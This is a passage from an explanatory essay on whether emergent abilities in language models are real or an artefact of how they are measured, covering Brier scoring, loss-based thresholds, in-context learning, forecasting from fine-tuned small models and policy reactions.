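The LaMDA rescoring depends on what the Brier score measures. For each question, the scorer takes the gap between the model's probability and the truth for every option (1 for the right one, 0 for the others), squares the gaps and adds them up. Lower is better. Du and colleagues compare two models that ignore a four-option question completely:

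- One always puts 100 percent on option A. It scores 0 when A is right, a quarter of the time, and 1 + 1 = 2 otherwise, so its average is 1.5.
- The other always puts 25 percent on each option. It scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 every time.

Both strategies get 25 percent accuracy if the uniform guesser breaks ties at random. A model family that moved from the first strategy to uniform guessing would halve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as real improvement.

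They then apply this to the LaMDA tasks, which have 2, 2, 4 and 5 options. They suspect that the published scores divide the total by the number of options, because one value would otherwise be implausibly low. If so, uniform guessing scores 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model does better than that. The smooth improvement in the smaller models would then reflect the same decline in overconfidence that the 2022 survey found in its log-probabilities, and the knowledge would still appear only at larger scale.

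Du and colleagues' rule is too strict in general, though. A model that always puts all its probability on one option and is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.80, worse than the uniform guesser, even though its accuracy is well above chance. This defence hardly applies to the small LaMDA models, whose accuracy was near chance. The arithmetic can also favour Schaeffer and colleagues. A model that puts 26 percent on the right option every time and splits the rest evenly scores 0.73 on the Brier measure and 100 percent on accuracy, so a minute gain in probability produces a perfect result. Brier scores and accuracy can mislead in opposite directions, so a careful test would report both alongside the score for blind guessing.

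### Long tasks and a middle position

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (December 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two camps. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height nears one metre. Barak accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation for many abrupt curves, but he doesn't accept that it makes all emergent abilities a mirage, because much real work has a similar threshold. A long piece of reasoning succeeds only if nearly every step does. If each of 20 steps works 90 percent of the time, the whole chain works 12 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent if each step works 99 percent of the time.

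Anyone can see that the steps in a sum are digits and measure each one separately. Barak argues that for many real tasks, nobody knows the right steps until somebody has solved the task. A developer might predict a new model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not. Barak and his colleagues also trained networks on parity problems, which ask whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Both the error and the loss dropped abruptly. Gradual progress was visible only in the networks' weights, and the researchers had to know what to look for there to measure it.

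I think this is the most useful reading of the dispute for anyone worried about dangerous abilities.

If a harmful task requires many steps to go right, the success rate for the whole task can still rise rapidly as a model improves steadily at each step.

### How much in-context learning explains

The jumps may also come from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes solved examples. Most of the tasks the survey cites used it, so a model could improve either because it had gained the ability being tested or because it had got better at picking up a pattern from examples. Sheng Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two in a 2024 ACL paper. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks and found that, without solved examples, the models did only slightly better than random guessing on all but two. The exceptions were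 a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words, which relies on formal knowledge of language.

Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, the use of examples in the prompt, is essential for the other abilities, and that instruction tuning does not produce genuine reasoning. If they are right, the long list of emergent abilities shrinks to one general skill plus memory and a command of language. People should then expect larger models to get better at following patterns, which is less alarming than if they kept acquiring unrelated new skills. But this would not mean that the jumps are just a result of how abilities are scored. If larger models use examples much better than small ones do, researchers would still need to explain when and why that skill appears.

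Berti and colleagues question how far Lu and colleagues' result applies to newer models, citing scores of 96.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and 87.7 percent for OpenAI's o3 on a set of PhD-level science questions. These scores show that the older models' limits were not permanent, but they don't refute Lu and colleagues' account of those models, because they don't show how the newer models get their answers.

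### How surveys and textbooks present the dispute

Recent reference works differ in how much weight they give to the measurement argument. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the metric the first thing to check. It advises researchers to replace exact match with a continuous score where possible, vary the prompts, remove the solved examples, and look for internal measures that change before the visible jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, also covers early internal signs in its section on phase transitions and emergence.

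Berti and colleagues disagree with the mirage view, but they also report a large study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transitions. Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Performance changed continuously with size on all twelve, though it did not always improve. This is good evidence against a universal size at which abilities appear, but weaker evidence about any single model family, because models with different data and training will jump at different sizes, and pooling them makes the jumps look like gradual change.

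Like Krakauer and colleagues, Berti and colleagues would rather settle the question by finding the mechanism inside the network than by debating the shape of the curves. For planning, however, a steep curve matters whatever its cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes sudden jumps as a problem for anyone trying to anticipate strategically relevant abilities. It also notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are and don't yet know whether new forecasting methods will help.

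## Whether compute sets the thresholds and whether they can be predicted

Wei, Tay and their co-authors never claimed that an ability needs a fixed amount of compute, and they supplied evidence that it doesn't. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance while a smaller PaLM model beat it. The tasks include spotting anachronisms, guessing films from emojis, solving logic grid puzzles and answering questions in Persian. The survey's appendix gives the size of each model:

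| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.90 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10^23 |

PaLM used only 8 percent less compute than GPT-3, so that comparison mostly shows the effect of using similar compute to train a smaller model on more text. LaMDA is a more informative comparison because it used almost twice PaLM's compute and a similar number of tokens. The difference in performance therefore probably comes from the training text or the model's design. Wei et al. mention PaLM's larger share of code and multilingual text, and its splitting of numbers into single digits, as possible reasons. They couldn't tell which of these mattered, because retraining a model of that size with one feature changed at a time would have been too expensive.

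### Pre-training loss instead of compute

The survey also plotted MMLU scores against perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. The graph looked much like the one for compute because, in the two model families it covered, models trained with more compute had lower loss. Separating the effects of compute and loss required comparing models of different sizes that had reached the same loss.

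Du and colleagues trained 31 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested these at regular points during training. The other 28 were smaller runs on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The 12 test datasets covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, pronouns, exams and maths problems.

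When the researchers plotted scores against compute, models of different sizes followed different curves on most of the tests. The curves merged when they plotted scores against pre-training loss instead. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), GSM8K (maths problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three larger models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The question format doesn't explain this, because scores rose smoothly on RACE, a reading test that is also multiple choice with solved examples in the prompt. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests are harder than the other eight.

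They repeated the MMLU and C-Eval measurements with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. Performance still began to improve at the same loss, once they ignored improvements in the Brier score that left it no better than blind guessing.

Their new definition replaces size with loss: an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. The old kind of threshold then follows from the new one. With the amount of training text fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N as

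L(N) = L_∞ + (N_0 / N)^α

where N_0 is a constant and L_∞ is the floor. If an ability appears once the loss drops below some value η, the model needs

N > N_0 · (η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

Because α is small, the power 1/α is large, and a slight change in loss changes the size threshold a lot. The same holds for the compute threshold. If the compute exponent is 0.050, as in the early scaling laws, and the loss has no floor, a training recipe that cuts the loss by 5 percent at every budget reaches any given loss with 0.95^20 of the compute, or about 36 percent. So two developers with slightly different data could easily report compute thresholds that differ by a factor of about three.

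The figure of 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), because the same number would mean something different if either changed. The agreement among four tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, since two of them contain the same maths problems and the other two are both multiple-choice exams. Du and colleagues found that scores follow loss in two outside model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but they could not look for the threshold in either because no Pythia model beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and Meta had not released LLaMA's intermediate versions.

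In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's loss figures and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI measured these losses on text from its own codebase, so they can't be compared with Du and colleagues' figure of 2.2.

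Anthropic's chief science officer replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but objects that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Figures relayed by oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) support this objection. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). Du and colleagues tested models that had only been through pre-training. Their case for loss over compute is strong for those models, but it doesn't apply to models that owe much of their ability to later training.

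### How far the MMLU threshold has moved

MMLU is convenient for comparing old and new models because so many developers report it. The compute figures here come from the usual formula. The creators of MMLU tested GPT-3, while Meta and Alibaba tested their own models:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 43.9 |
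| LLaMA-13B | 2023 | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 52.8 |

LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 with a quarter of the compute. Du and colleagues credit more training tokens and better-filtered text. Qwen3-0.6B has roughly 290 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, but its training took about 40 percent of GPT-3's compute, which is more than LLaMA-13B used. Earlier Qwen models also generated some of its training text, and the formula leaves out the compute that went into those models.

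Neither model proves that the threshold itself has fallen, because GPT-3's crossing point could have been anywhere between 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and both newer models fall inside that range. They do show that a developer can now get a better score with less compute. The minimum needed is probably lower than what these models used, since developers often train small models on far more text than would make the best use of training compute, so that the models cost less to run.

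Estimates of how fast the required compute is falling differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of a factor of about 3 per year for 2012 to 2023, and puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at 16 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places different tests on one scale, estimates a factor of about 6 per year. The high figure includes gains from post-training. It also depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, that used so much compute to reach a new level of capability that almost any successor looks efficient by comparison.

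Better data may account for most of the gain in pre-training efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired public datasets from 2019 to 2025 with training recipes from the same years. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. This fits the tentative explanation in the survey for PaLM's strong results. However, Patel and Han used training budgets of up to 10^19 operations, about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's, and their tests were fairly easy.

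Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in frontier capabilities in recent years, although he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each, in many cases far less. That ceiling is about 320 times GPT-3's compute, so scale still matters. But a compute figure from 2022 is a poor guide to what a model trained with the same compute can do in 2026.

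### What became of the flat tasks

The survey called the tasks on which every model scored at chance "prime candidates for future emergence". Models began to succeed at some of these tasks within months, without getting bigger. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues reported in late 2022 that, when prompted to write out their steps, the largest models of the day could do multistep arithmetic, track shuffled objects and solve "web of lies", a puzzle about who is telling the truth. The earlier flat curves on these tasks had shown only that models failed when they had to answer immediately.

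Models took longer to solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of the original puzzles in 2024. OpenAI's o3, released the next year, solved between 41 and 53 percent, depending on how long it reasoned. Their losses, as listed by oaoage, are almost the same (0.904 and 0.902), so better pre-training can't explain much of the gain. The likely cause is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering.

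In May 2025, o3 scored only 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent. This time it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the underlying models, because they were also improving quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

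The same pattern appears across many tests. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In Epoch AI's study of four capability measures, progress accelerated on three. The exception is based on a coding test called WeirdML, which allows five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

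Models later improved on tasks where the survey's curves were flat, as Wei et al. expected, but often for reasons other than greater scale. Extending those curves to larger models with the same prompts and training would have left out the main causes of progress on ARC and the written-out puzzles.

### Forecasting a jump from small models

Wei said in 2023 that some behaviours could not be predicted even from a model with half the compute. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) were able to make predictions from models with even less compute in some cases. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on examples of one task. A model that scores at chance with a few examples in its prompt may do better after fine-tuning on a few hundred. With more fine-tuning examples, weaker models can also score above chance.

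They describe the score on a task as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pre-training loss, B is roughly the chance level and A is the slope of the later rise. E is the loss at which the rise begins, so it is the number to predict. Fine-tuning on D examples shifts E according to

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data, fit the constants, and extrapolate the curve down to the few examples that would fit in a prompt. The value of E at that point is the forecast for few-shot prompting.

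To test this, they fitted the curve to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model called OpenLLaMA, saved at different stages of training. They checked the forecast against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They used MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). A forecast counted as a success if it came within 0.1 nats of the true value, a nat being the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. All four succeeded. Then they removed the strongest 3-billion versions to find out how early a forecast would still work:

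| Test | How far ahead, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The MMLU forecasts failed with anything below about 10^22 operations. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though another, made from weaker models, had succeeded. Snell and colleagues attributed this to noise.

A tolerance of 0.1 nats is also generous. At a loss of around 2, it is 5 percent of the loss, which corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in compute under the early scaling laws. A forecast could therefore pass the test with an error almost as large as the fourfold lead it offers, though many of the actual errors were much smaller.

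On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16 percent. The researchers also predicted that a larger LLaMA 2, trained on the same data, would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast because Meta never released such a model.

Snell and colleagues admit how limited their method is. OpenAI had made forecasts a thousand times ahead in compute, but only for tasks on which the smaller models already had some success. A fourfold lead in compute would not have covered the 14-fold gap between GPT-3's two largest models. The method also needs a known task with training examples, and it may work less well for AI agents that have to combine many skills. The researchers don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might bring out an ability the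 model already has, or it might speed up a change that more pre-training would have caused.

Variation between training runs also makes thresholds harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues found that two models of the same size can succeed or fail because of the random seed, so a task may have no single threshold, and a forecaster should give a probability of success at each size. The OpenLLaMA test couldn't detect this variation because it included only one training run per size.

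Much of the later forecasting work predicts broad measures rather than individual jumps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses its common scale to project overall capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people, and considers what would happen if spending on compute slowed. Averages like these are easier to project than results on single tests because sudden gains on different tasks partly smooth each other out, but for the same reason they can't be used to predict when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

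### What policymakers took from the dispute

The House Science Committee wrote that the survey had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", referring to the work of Schaeffer and colleagues. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is more careful. It notes that the survey had itself warned about all-or-nothing scoring, and that critics found the smoother metrics only after the jumps had happened. It also corrects exaggeration in the other direction, such as a claim on the television programme *60 Minutes* that AI systems were teaching themselves unexpected skills.

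CSET and Barak both worry mainly that complex tasks are hard to break down in advance into parts that improve smoothly. In a RAND Corporation experiment, for example, groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks to find out whether access to a language model helped. It didn't seem to. It would be hard to design a smooth measure for predicting the scale at which a future model would help with such plans.

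Expert forecasts also had a mixed record. In competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests a year later, but their 2022 forecasts were much more accurate. Testing a finished model also has limits, because a test can show that the model has an ability but rarely that it lacks one, and a new prompting technique can raise scores after testing ends. CSET notes that people can't forecast capabilities they haven't thought to measure, and it calls for more research into measurement and prediction, including of effects outside benchmarks.
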